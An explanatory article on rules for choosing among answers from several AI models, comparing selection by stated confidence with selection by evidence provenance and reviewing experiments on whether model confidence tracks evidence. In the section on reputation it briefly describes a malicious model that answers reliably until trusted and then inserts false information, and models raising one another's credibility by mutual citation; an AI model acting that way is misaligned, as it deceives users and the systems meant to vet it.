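# Choosing among AI answers by the evidence behind them instead of stated confidence

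## Choosing one answer among several AI systems

When several AI systems answer the same question, their answers often differ, and a rule is needed to choose which one the user gets. The systems may be different language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it), repeated runs of one model, or agents, which are models that can search, run code and act over many steps. A source is any model, agent or person that supplies an answer or a forecast. Many rules for choosing among sources rely on stated confidence, the probability or certainty that a source gives for its own answer. Stated confidence is easy to collect, but a source can state high confidence in an answer with very little evidence behind it, and a rule that picks the most confident answer will then pass over a source with better evidence. The alternative is to choose by the evidence each source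 had for its answer.

The rule for choosing among the models' answers can affect accuracy considerably. *RE-PRESENT* (2026) compared ways of combining language models on seven multiple-choice benchmarks. With models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the best single-round rule got 80.31% of questions right on average, while at least one model in the group had the right answer 92.93% of the time. With models of 14 to 32 billion parameters, the figures were 86.67% and 95.40%. Probably no rule can close this gap entirely, because a model that guesses is sometimes right by luck, and nothing shows that the lucky guess is the one to trust.

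### Ensembles, routers and judges

An ensemble collects answers from all its members and then counts or averages them. The simplest rule is a majority vote. *Confidence-Aware Aggregation for Multimodal Audio Reasoning* (2026), which draws many answers to the same question and computes a certainty score for each, compares this rule with two others. Maximum-confidence selection takes the answer with the highest score. The other rule ranks the answers by score and gives higher-ranked answers larger votes, with an exponent α controlling how much larger. When α is near zero, the votes are nearly equal and the rule amounts to a majority vote. As α grows without limit, only the most confident answer counts. Giving some weight to confidence can help. In a small study with one OpenAI model and eight classification tasks, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026)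 found that votes weighted by stated confidence beat a plain majority.

A router decides which model answers a question, usually before any model has produced an answer. Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, distinguish this from a cascade, in which a small model answers first and the system passes the question to a larger one if the first answer looks inadequate. They also list the signals such systems use: the wording of the question, facts about the models such as cost, speed and specialism, feedback from earlier use, and, once an answer exists, confidence scores or the output of a separate checker. Of these, a model's specialism is the closest to information about its evidence, but it describes the model in general, not the evidence available to it on a particular question.

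Routing is already a large business. Mills (2026) reported in *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs*, published by Axios, that the payments company Stripe had agreed to buy the routing company OpenRouter for more than $8 billion. Microsoft's *Model router in Foundry Models* describes a working router that chooses among more than 40 models. It discards the models that cannot serve the request, for example because the request includes an image, then estimates how well each remaining model would answer and picks one according to whether the customer wants quality, low cost or a balance. An earlier router, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), learned from when users switched models, which responses they preferred and measured correctness.

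A judge is a model or person that reads competing answers and decides between them. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) gives judge models one argument for each party in a legal dispute and requires them to end by naming the party that should win. For a biomedical question-answering competition, Ribeiro, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B*, used majority voting on yes/no questions in the first batch, and also built a system in which a language model evaluates the candidate answers and selects among them. In commercial products, the judge may write a new answer instead. Thomson Reuters describes a product from the search company Perplexity that sends each query to three models and has a fourth, the "chair", combine their answers. Microsoft leaves the decision to the user. Its Model Council runs a GPT model and a Claude model on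 the same question, keeps both reports, and adds a summary of where they agree and differ.

A judge can in principle weigh the reasons behind an answer, which a vote cannot do. Whether a model does so in practice is less certain, because its choices can also depend on features that have little to do with evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that strong judge models agree with human preferences more than 80% of the time, but also favour longer answers, answers in certain positions, and answers they wrote themselves.

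### The probability terms

The rules for combining sources use a small set of terms from statistics.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | A number from 0 to 1 for how likely a claim is to be true | 0.8 suits a claim of a kind that proves true 8 times in 10 |
| Log-odds | The logarithm of p/(1−p) | p = 0.8 gives odds of 4 to 1 and log-odds of ln 4 ≈ 1.39 |
| Prior and posterior | The probability before and after taking in some evidence | From a prior of 0.5, evidence four times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false gives a posterior of 0.8 |
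| Calibration | Agreement between stated probabilities and how often the answers are right | Of 100 answers at 80% confidence, 80 are right; if only 60 are, the source is overconfident |
| Brier score | The squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), averaged over questions | A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false |
| Log loss | Minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, averaged over questions | A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.22 if the claim is true and 1.61 if it is false |

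Lower is better on both the Brier score and log loss. They differ most when a near-certain forecast is wrong. A forecast of 0.99 for a false claim receives 0.98 on the Brier score, which cannot exceed 1, and 4.6 on log loss, which has no upper limit.

Log-odds are useful because independent pieces of evidence add on this scale. Evidence that is four times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false adds 1.39, whatever the prior. It raises a prior of 0.5 to 0.8, and a prior of 0.2 to 0.5. A second, independent piece of the same strength adds another 1.39, which raises the first case from 0.8 to about 0.94.

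Calibration does not measure evidence, though it is easy to assume it does. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated without checking the weather at all. A colleague with satellite images announces 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and is also calibrated because rain follows at those rates. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.21 and 0.09. The difference comes entirely from the satellite images, and a check of calibration alone would miss it.

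### Selecting an answer, pooling probabilities, pooling evidence

A system with several sources can use them in three ways. It can select one of their answers, pool their probabilities by using a formula to combine them into one, or pool their evidence and form a single judgement from all of it.

Weighted voting is a form of selection, however elaborate the weights. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) points out that changing the weights can change which proposed answer wins but cannot produce an answer that nobody proposed. Pooling probabilities can produce such an answer. Suppose one model gives option X a probability of 0.50, Y 0.45 and Z 0.05, and another gives Z 0.50, Y 0.45 and X 0.05. A vote can only return X or Z, but averaging the probabilities puts Y first, at 0.45 against 0.275 for each of the others.

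The right formula for pooling depends on how the sources relate to each other. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work through the case of two sources that report 0.3 and 0.8 on the same yes/no question. If the reports describe alternative cases, only one of which applies (two readings of an ambiguous question, say), and the cases are equally likely, then the average is correct and the answer is 0.55. If instead each source is calibrated, both started from a prior of 0.5, and their evidence is independent once the true answer is fixed, their odds multiply and the answer is 0.63. For a general prior π the formula is

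combined odds = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π)/π,

where o₁ and o₂ are the odds each source reports. The last factor removes one copy of the prior, which both reports contain. With a prior of 0.3 the formula gives 0.8, because a source that reports 0.3 has then learned nothing that moved it, and only the other source has evidence to contribute. So a report of 0.3 may be evidence against the claim or no evidence at all, and the number by itself does not settle which.

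Sometimes no formula for combining stated probabilities can settle a question. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes two agents who need to establish whether a customer received the right connector. One knows which type the customer ordered and the other knows which type arrived. If there are two equally likely types, chosen independently, each agent's correct probability of a match is 50% whatever it observes. The agents can answer the question by telling each other the connector types, but not by exchanging their 50% estimates. Each type is private evidence, which only one source has, while shared evidence is known to all of them. Pooling evidence is therefore the most powerful of the three operations, but it needs longer or better-chosen messages and a recipient that can use them properly.

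### Evidence provenance

A system that cannot pool the evidence may still have information about it. Evidence provenance is information about what a source saw and where that material came from. For a given source and a given question, it consists of the answers to four questions:

1. What did the source have access to?
2. Did that material bear on the question?
3. Did the source use it?
4. Did other sources draw on the same root?

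Two sources can be identical except for the information they have access to. Kanoulas, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-centric Information Access*, propose simulating thousands of expert systems by giving a single language model different document collections, such as financial reports for a finance expert and documents on cinema for a cinema expert. A model also has access to what it learned in training, which is harder to establish. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, notes that a model instructed only to paraphrase a report may still correct it or add to it from its training.

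A model can receive relevant material and still fail to use it. In one of Chu and Shen's tests, a model received a complete table of 1,024 entries in compressed form, along with the entry to look up, and answered 22 of 25 cases correctly. When allowed to reason at greater length, the same model answered all 25 correctly.

An evidence root is an original observation or document from which one or more reports descend. Bara's example is a firm that three analysts expect to default. In one version, they separately examine the firm's audited accounts, payment data from its banks, and interviews with its suppliers. In the other, all three rely on the same credit-rating report. The votes and confidence may be identical, but the first set of forecasts has three roots and the second has one. Treating the second set as three independent pieces of evidence is double counting. Bara also points out that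 separate roots do not guarantee independence, because two datasets may sample the same population or two documents may share an unrecorded origin. A source that gains from appearing independent also has a reason to misreport its roots.

Provenance is easy to confuse with three more familiar grounds for trust. The first is a source's accuracy over many past questions. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) explains that if models make their errors independently, the best weighted vote on a yes/no question weights each model by the log-odds of its accuracy. A model that is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 1.39, and one that is right 55% of the time gets 0.20. But these weights don't change when a usually well-informed model lacks the document needed to answer a particular question.

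Reputation is further removed from the evidence, since it depends on what users and other systems think of a source. Kanoulas and colleagues observe that new models have no history to judge, and that a malicious model could answer reliably until it ranks as an expert and then introduce false information. They add that several models can raise one another's credibility by citing each other. Even an honest citation shows only that the source named a document, not that the answer depends on it.

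### An example with a company filing

Suppose two models answer many yes/no questions about whether a company's profits will rise. Model A has the company's latest filing in its input. It is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence. Model B has only old news stories. It is right 55% of the time and reports 95% confidence.

Maximum-confidence selection always takes B's answer, because B's stated confidence is 95% and A's is 80%, so it is right on 55% of the questions. Selection by access takes the answer of the model with the latest filing, which is always A, and is right on 80%. The table's scores also favour A, whose Brier score is 0.16. B's is about 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 earned by reporting 50% on every question.

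In principle, a rule could do better here than selection by access. If the two models err independently, B is right and A wrong on 11% of the questions, so a perfect selector would score 91%. Selection by access can't identify those questions. It also can't provide the posterior probability that the two reports jointly support, which depends on what the old news adds to the filing.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to confidence, because B's poor calibration could be corrected. A record of B's earlier answers could justify replacing its 95% with 55%, and maximum-confidence selection would then choose A as well. This correction works only as long as B's evidence stays the same. Suppose the next question concerns a different company, and B has the latest filing while A has the old news. A rule based on past accuracy still chooses A, and so does the corrected confidence rule if both models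 report the same numbers as before. Selection by access switches to B. Confidence could also reveal the change, but only if it rises and falls with the evidence a model has received.

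## Whether stated confidence follows the evidence a model has seen

Evidence sensitivity is how much a source's confidence changes when the evidence changes and the question stays the same. If a model is sensitive, people can use its confidence to tell that it lacks evidence, even when they don't know what it has seen. Whether language models behave this way depends partly on how one measures their confidence, because different methods can give very different numbers.

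### How to measure a model's confidence

The most direct way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model, and the number or category it gives in reply is called verbalized confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, showed each model a question, the answer options and the answer it had already chosen, and asked it to pick one of ten confidence classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Models also express confidence in ordinary prose, using words such as "likely" or "I think", which someone has to translate into numbers.

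Token probabilities come from the calculation that produces the answer. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and before each one the model computes a score for every token it could write next. On a multiple-choice question, one can take the scores for the answer letters and turn them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(ℓ_k) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j),

where ℓ_k is the score of letter k and the sum runs over all the letters. The confidence is the probability of the chosen letter. A related measure, P(True), presents the model with its own answer and uses the probability that the next token is "True". Both need access to the scores, which providers do not always give.

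Self-consistency can be calculated from a model's answers alone. It is the share of replies that give the most common answer when the model is asked the same question K times, with some randomness in how it picks its tokens. If 40 of 50 replies give the same answer, the self-consistency is 0.8.

Output probabilities are the oldest of these measures of confidence. By 2017, Hendrycks and Gimpel had made a classifier's highest output probability the standard baseline for detecting its mistakes. Papers introduced the other methods for language models in 2022 and 2023, and the early results were encouraging. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues reported that token probabilities could be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and Lin, Hilton and Evans taught a model to express calibrated uncertainty in words. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback were better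 calibrated in their stated confidence than in their token probabilities. Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency to raise accuracy on reasoning problems, and Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, describes it as a popular technique for that purpose. Researchers began using it as a confidence score later, as Ding (2026) points out in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*.

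Later work has been less favourable. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) cite several studies in which the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant made its calibration worse. A model's stated confidence can also contradict its token probabilities. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested a small Llama model on medical questions and found that it stated 97% confidence on average, while its token probabilities averaged 28%.

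One explanation is that token probabilities and verbalized confidence draw on different things inside the model. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes two possibilities, that verbalized confidence simply repeats the token probabilities or that it is a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Kumaran and colleagues found evidence for something like the second. In four models, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than verbalized confidence did, but verbalized confidence still helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after they controlled for token probabilities. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, increasing internal activity along a direction associated with confidence made the model decline less often, and decreasing it had the opposite effect. Models therefore seem to have internal confidence that affects what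 they do, but this does not establish that the confidence depends on the right things. A model could evaluate the fit between a question and an answer without noticing that it lacks the relevant document.

Confidence words also have no fixed meaning. In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) measured what each phrase meant for each model by taking the share of the model's answers containing it that were right. They tested seven models on seven datasets. When they estimated these shares on one part of a dataset and applied them to the rest, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 8 percentage points. When they applied them to a different dataset, the gap was 18 points, slightly worse than the 17 for confidence that the models stated as numbers. The numbers were not fitted to earlier answers in this way, so comparing them with the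 8-point gap somewhat favors the words. A phrase's accuracy largely rose and fell with the model's overall accuracy on the dataset, which suggests that the models kept using the same phrases when the questions got harder.

A phrase might still track a model's internal confidence, even if it does not track accuracy. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this on 13 models and 11 datasets in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, measuring internal confidence by agreement between repeated samples. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error in inferring GPT-5's internal confidence from its phrases was 0.11 within a dataset and 0.26 across datasets, compared with 0.08 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Different phrases also corresponded to similar levels of confidence. For most models, the ranking of phrases by confidence was fairly stable across datasets, but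 much of this stability came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan excluded unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from 0.86 to 0.39. Whether a model hedges at all is therefore a much better guide to its internal confidence than which hedge it uses.

### Why calibration is not enough

In symbols, calibration requires that for every level of confidence p,

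P(correct | confidence = p) = p.

This condition does not involve the evidence, so a source can satisfy it even if it is overconfident when badly informed and underconfident when well informed, as long as the two errors cancel.

A model's stated confidence can be perfectly calibrated without showing which answers had evidence behind them. For example, suppose a model has the relevant document for half of its questions. It is right 90% of the time with the document and 50% of the time without it, but it always reports 70% confidence. Its confidence matches its overall accuracy, which is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70%, but is the same whether or not it had the document.

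Stated confidence can't guide a choice between two models that both report 70% whether or not they have the relevant document. Suppose each model is right 90% of the time with the document and 50% without it, and exactly one of them has it for each question. Choosing by confidence is then the same as choosing at random, which gets 70% right, while choosing the model with the document gets 90% right. Correcting the confidence from past results would not help, because each model reports the same number in both cases.

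What the rule needs is calibration within each state of the evidence e:

P(correct | confidence = p, evidence = e) = p.

A model that met this condition could report 90% confidence with the document and 50% without it. Its Brier score would be 0.17, compared with 0.21 for the model that always reports 70%.

Researchers can also use the stricter condition to judge experimental results. If it holds, average confidence equals accuracy whatever evidence the model has, so when researchers remove evidence, average confidence should fall by as many points as accuracy does. The drop need not be proportional to the amount of material removed, because two-thirds of a video may contain nothing that bears on the question.

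### Experiments that remove evidence

In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) tested whether a model's confidence changed when it saw about two-thirds fewer video frames. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model now several generations old, answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short clips, once with 15 to 18 still frames from each clip and once with 6. Its mean stated confidence fell from 0.832 to 0.804, and the median was 0.9 both times. Token confidence, which Ortiz measured in a separate run with a simpler prompt, rose slightly from 0.870 to 0.876. Ortiz concludes that the model's confidence does not follow the available evidence.

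This result is much less damning when compared with the change in accuracy, which fell by 3.8 points, from 76.4% to 72.6%, while stated confidence fell by 2.8. Filtering by confidence also still worked. About 9% of answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.71 were wrong with either number of frames, though the share of questions that reached that level fell from 64% to 54% with 6 frames. There is better evidence that confidence is insensitive to what the model has seen in a variant that showed it only the first half of each clip. Accuracy then fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but token confidence fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. With 300 questions, some of that difference could be due to chance.

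Fog allows a cleaner test because enough of it removes all the evidence. In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) added simulated fog to 1,000 photographs, reducing visibility in eight steps from 250 metres to about 2 metres. They marked one object in each photograph with a red box, drawn over the fog so that it stayed visible, and asked five small models which of four things the box contained. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

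| Model | Accuracy, clear image | Accuracy, densest fog | Token confidence, densest fog | Stated confidence, densest fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.38 | no usable reply |

In the densest fog, all five models did about as well as they did on a blank grey image. Four of them remained confident by both measures, although Qwen3-VL-4B's stated confidence fell appreciably. SmolVLM2's token confidence fell along with its accuracy but was also too low in clear conditions. When the prompt told Qwen3-VL-2B to give a low number if the image was too unclear, its mean stated confidence in the densest fog was 0.96, higher than the 0.90 under the ordinary wording.

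A fifth answer option worked far better. At 7.8 metres of visibility, the four confident models chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" on 85% to 97% of the questions. Apparently these models could detect that the image was unreadable, but their confidence did not reflect it. However, how often they chose the option depended on its wording and the question format. When it read "I don't know" instead, Qwen3-VL-2B chose it on 53% of the questions, down from 85%. In a yes/no version of the task, the four models chose the original option on at most 10% of the questions at the same visibility. All five models have 2 to 5 billion parameters, so the leading models might well do better.

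Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the correct option in 500 medical examination questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5's mean stated confidence fell from 0.81 to 0.69 and GPT-4o's from 0.91 to 0.86, while Llama 3 8B's rose from 0.91 to 0.97. GPT-4o chose the new option most often, on 38% of the questions, and GPT-5 chose it on 19%. GPT-5 had answered 83% of the original questions correctly, so its accuracy fell by 64 percentage points, while its mean stated confidence fell by 12.

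That is a serious failure of confidence, but it is doubtful that it shows insensitivity to evidence, because the facts in each question stayed the same and only the list of answers changed. If a model worked out the right answer but it was not on the list, avoiding an option that cited a lack of information might be reasonable. Tahermazandarani and colleagues also added warnings that clinical details might be missing, and they count it against the models that confidence hardly changed. But no details were missing and accuracy hardly changed either, so steady confidence was the right response.

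In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) varied the facts of the case and found that the model's confidence changed in response. The model, gpt-4.1-nano, had to decide whether a patient's cognitive problems came from an Alzheimer-type disorder or from depression. Nazzal built 45 artificial case descriptions with five levels of evidence, from strongly favouring one diagnosis to strongly favouring the other. At each level, some cases were clear, some contained conflicting signs, and some lacked informative items such as cognitive test results or a relative's account. The model saw every case under three versions of the prompt, for a total of 135 trials.

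Missing information lowered confidence by 4.8 points in a regression that controlled for the prompt and for how strongly the evidence favoured one diagnosis. The second control matters because removing items from a case also makes its evidence less one-sided overall. Without these controls, average confidence fell by almost 10 points, from 81% for clear cases to 71% for cases with missing information. Conflicting signs had no effect in the regression. This may not be the weakness Nazzal considers it to be, because a sign pointing the other way subtracts from the total evidence on the log-odds scale, and if a model's confidence already reflected that total, there would be no reason for it to fall again.

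The model's confidence was too high in one group of cases, the moderately Alzheimer-like ones with conflicting signs, where it reported 73% on average but was right on only 4 of 9 trials. The experiment is also small, and naming the two diagnoses instead of labelling them A and B lowered confidence by 3.2 points, almost as much as the adjusted effect of missing information. But the result does not seem limited to one weak model. When Nazzal repeated the test with GPT-5.5, the model got every case with a definite answer right, and its confidence still varied with the strength and completeness of the evidence.

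The medical case descriptions were short, and a reader could see fairly easily what a full one would contain. It is harder to notice that a video has lost a crucial moment, or that a newer company filing exists. This may be why Nazzal found confidence more sensitive to missing evidence than the other experiments did, although the models and tasks differ in too many ways to be sure. A system that relies on confidence to detect missing evidence needs to be tested with its own models and kind of material.

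### What repeated sampling can reveal

Self-consistency does not depend on a model's description of itself, but it is still an imperfect guide to correctness. In Ding's study, 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected 265,000 answers from three OpenAI models of the GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples for each question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and from AIME, a mathematics competition. Higher agreement among the samples was associated with more correct answers in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and question set, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59.

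The largest model, gpt-4.1, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the GPQA results, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini was less consistent and slightly more accurate. Ding calls gpt-4.1 the frontier model because it was the top of its family, but it lacks the training in extended reasoning that newer models have. Claude Opus 4.7 showed a similar pattern in a smaller check with 48 questions and 10 samples each. It reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. A few of the questions may have faulty answer keys, which would make both models look worse than they are.

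Some of the agreement came from the order of the options rather than the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, gpt-4.1 kept the same majority answer across orders on only 56% of them, and gpt-4.1-mini on 35%. Fifty samples with the options in a fixed order would not have revealed this, since any preference for a position affects all fifty alike.

Sampling a model repeatedly shows how consistently it answers from the material it has, but not whether that material is correct. Let q be the probability that the model gives its most common answer to a question when it has a particular set of material. The share of K samples that give this answer estimates q with a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/K), which is about 0.06 for q = 0.8 and 50 samples. More samples improve the estimate of q, but if the material is an out-of-date news story, the model may give the same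 out-of-date answer all fifty times.

Repeated sampling can reveal, and often correct, mistakes that a model makes only some of the time. A model that answers a yes/no question correctly on 60% of independent attempts will have a correct majority among 25 samples about 85% of the time. If it is right on only 40% of attempts, the majority will be wrong about 85% of the time, so voting increases the error rate. Low agreement means that the model does not reliably reach any one answer from the material it has. Measuring agreement during sampling can also save money. In a simulation on the stored answers, Ding stopped sampling once the replies agreed and used 60% fewer samples with no increase in errors.

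Strong models often give the same answer each time they are asked a question, which leaves little disagreement to use in choosing among answers. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found that leading models gave the same answer all five times on 92% to 97% of 77 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. On a set of 1,037 questions, using GPT-5's majority answer instead of its first corrected only 18 mistakes, though it introduced none. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues raised the randomness setting from 0.7 to 1.0, with 25 samples at each level, the most common answer changed in only 2.9% of cases. Different models can also make the same mistakes, so agreement between them does not guarantee a correct answer either.

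Finding out whether an answer depends on a piece of evidence requires changing the evidence and asking again. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of each image that the question was about and compared the token probabilities before and after. Across six models and three sets of questions, the probabilities hardly changed on 40% to 97% of the items. Blurring the whole image usually did change them. In a check of one model on 200 items, the probabilities hardly changed on 42% of items when Zhang blurred only the relevant part, and on 6% when the blur covered the whole image.

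Information about the blur did reach the models. On 83 of the insensitive items, a simple classifier applied to each model's image-processing component distinguished blurred images from clear ones 72% to 79% of the time, but the models' top answer changed on only 2% to 11% of those items. Some of this stability is probably legitimate, since a blurred dog can still be recognisable as a dog.

This kind of test checks one part of provenance, whether a source used the material it had. It does not reliably identify wrong answers. On a set of questions about which objects are present, Qwen3-VL got 10.5% wrong in the fifth of items with the least sensitivity to the picture and none wrong in the fifth with the most. On a set about basic visual features, the error rate was 15% in the least sensitive fifth and 25% in the most sensitive. A model can ignore a picture and still answer correctly from general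 knowledge, or use the picture and misread it.

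## Selecting and weighting answers by confidence

A model's confidence may track its evidence only loosely and still be good enough for choosing among several answers. How reliable it has to be depends on the rule for choosing or combining them. Maximum-confidence selection relies on confidence alone, while a weighted vote or average relies on it less because the other answers also affect the result.

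### When to take the most confident answer

Maximum-confidence selection requires each source's stated confidence to be its true chance of being right given what it saw, so that 80% means the same from every source. Suppose two such sources have independent evidence on a yes/no question with even prior odds, and one is 80% sure of yes while the other is 70% sure of no. As probabilities of yes, these are the 0.8 and 0.3 that combined to 63% earlier, and their log-odds sum to 1.39 − 0.85 = 0.54. The sum always favors the more confident source's answer, so choosing that answer is the best possible use of the two reports.

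Outside this simple case, maximum-confidence selection can miss the best answer even when every source's confidence is correct. If a third source is also 70% sure of no, the sum is −0.31 and the better answer is no, even though the most confident source still favours yes. An uneven base rate can also lead to the wrong choice. Suppose 70% of claims of a certain kind are false. A source that knows only this can correctly report 70% confidence in no. Another source has a document that raises the probability of yes from 30% to 60%. Both numbers are correct and the best answer is yes, but maximum-confidence selection picks no, the answer from the source without the document.

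The rule can also fail when one source has all of the other's evidence and more. An early news report might make yes 80% likely, and a later correction might lower that to 40%. A source that has read only the report is then 80% confident in yes, while a source that has read both is 60% confident in no. The rule selects yes, even though the source that answered no had more evidence.

### Adding uninformed models

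In practice, stated confidence levels are often wrong. The uninformed model in the company filing example was overconfident on every question, but with many models, even occasional overconfidence can cause problems. Suppose one informed model always reports 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, while n uninformed models are each right 55% of the time. On any question, each uninformed model independently reports more than 80% with probability 0.2, whether or not its answer is right.

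Maximum-confidence selection takes the informed model's answer only if no uninformed model goes above 80%, which has probability 0.8ⁿ. Its accuracy is therefore

0.8ⁿ × 0.80 + (1 − 0.8ⁿ) × 0.55 = 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.8ⁿ.

| Uninformed models | Chance of selecting the informed model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% |
| 1 | 80% | 75% |
| 2 | 64% | 71% |
| 5 | 33% | 63% |
| 10 | 11% | 58% |
| 20 | 1% | 55% |

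Every added model lowers the accuracy, although none is more overconfident than the others. With more models, it is more likely that at least one is overconfident on a given question, and one is enough to determine which answer is selected. In this example, a plain majority vote with ten uninformed models is right 69% of the time if all eleven models err independently, compared with 58% for maximum-confidence selection. The best weighted vote, which uses log-odds weights, is right about 80% of the time. The ten uninformed models therefore add almost nothing to the informed one, but a suitable rule can keep them from lowering accuracy.

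The result assumes that high confidence from an uninformed model means nothing. If the answers it gave with more than 80% confidence were right with probability q, accuracy would approach q instead of 55% as n grew, so the extra models would do harm whenever q was below 80%. The result also depends on the uninformed models being overconfident independently of one another. If all ten were overconfident on the same questions, accuracy would stay at 75%, the same as with one. In a majority vote, by contrast, models that fail together do more harm than models that fail separately.

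### Experiments with pairs of people

Psychologists have studied confidence in joint decisions for longer than AI researchers have. In *Optimally interacting minds* (2010), Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues gave pairs of people a visual task. Each person saw two displays of six patches for 85 milliseconds each and had to pick the display containing a patch with stronger contrast, according to *Joint perceptual decision-making*. If the two disagreed, they talked until they agreed on an answer. Pairs with nearly equal visual sensitivity did better than their better member, even without being told whether their answers were right, but pairs with very different sensitivities did worse than their better member.

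Memory Key's *Two heads are not always better than one* reports that experimenters sometimes secretly gave one partner a noisier image, and that the pair's joint decisions were then worse than the better partner's own. A model with an out-of-date document is in much the same position as the person with the noisier image, because neither knows that the other source has better information.

A mathematical model explains why unequal pairs do badly. In *Information-sharing and aggregation models for interacting minds* (2011), each person i perceives a signal xᵢ with noise σᵢ and shares only the ratio zᵢ = xᵢ/σᵢ, which serves as that person's confidence. The pair adds the two ratios, so if the members disagree, the more confident one decides. *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* (2019) gives the pair's sensitivity under this model as

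s_pair = (s₁ + s₂)/√2,

where s₁ and s₂ are the members' own sensitivities. The pair beats its better member only if the worse member is at least √2 − 1, or about 41%, as sensitive. A partner half as sensitive improves the result by 6%, while a partner one-fifth as sensitive makes it 15% worse.

Each person measures the signal relative to their own noise, so the same ratio is weaker evidence from a poor observer than from a good one. Even someone who sees only noise will have a ratio larger than 1 in size on about a third of the trials. If the members shared the signal and the noise level separately, they would know how reliable each of them was, and the pair's sensitivity would be √(s₁² + s₂²), which is never below that of the better member. With a partner one-fifth as sensitive, the pair would then do 2% better than its better member instead of 15% worse.

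Conversation seems to supply some of this knowledge. *Does interaction matter?* compared discussion with a rule that takes the more confident person's answer. Both methods were equally accurate when partners were about equally reliable, but the rule was less accurate when their reliability differed. People in discussion considered how credible their partner's confidence was, which the rule cannot do. In *Joint Decision-Making in Robot Teleoperation* (2025), taking the more confident answer worked better in pairs whose confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

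The problem is more serious when the more confident partner is reliably wrong. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, paired people who never met and took the more confident answer on each trial, which reproduced the advantage of two heads over one. But on questions where most participants were wrong, this rule did worse than the better individual. Koriat's explanation is that confidence depends on how many people would give the same answer, not on whether it is correct. Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, reports that on questions most people get wrong, people are more confident in the wrong answer than in the right one.

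Correcting everyone's confidence from past results would not solve this, because high confidence goes with accuracy on most questions and the relationship reverses only on some. We would need to know in advance which questions those are. Psychologist Ralph Hertwig, quoted in the British Psychological Society's account of the study, asks whether any cues identify them, since on those questions it would be better to follow the least confident person. Language models that learned from much the same text may share popular mistakes in a similar way, though Koriat's experiments are only about people.

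### Confidence-based rules for language models

Some evidence also favours using confidence. In *Uncertainty-Aware Answer Selection for Improved Reasoning in Multi-LLM Systems*, Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that a model will be more confident about a question if it saw a similar example in training. If the training data are correct, the most confident model is likely to be right. Confidence would then indicate relevant evidence, as a selection rule needs it to.

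Their method, however, does not simply choose the most confident model. It asks all N models how probable they find each answer and averages the results:

Score(Y) = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/T) log Pᵢ(Y),

where Pᵢ(Y) is the probability that model i assigns to the text of answer Y, and T is the number of tokens in it. The average stops a model from winning just because it assigns high probabilities to its own text. But it also means that the score partly measures agreement. If only one model has learned the relevant fact, its answer can lose because the others find it improbable. The method applies the score only when the models' answers produce no clear majority.

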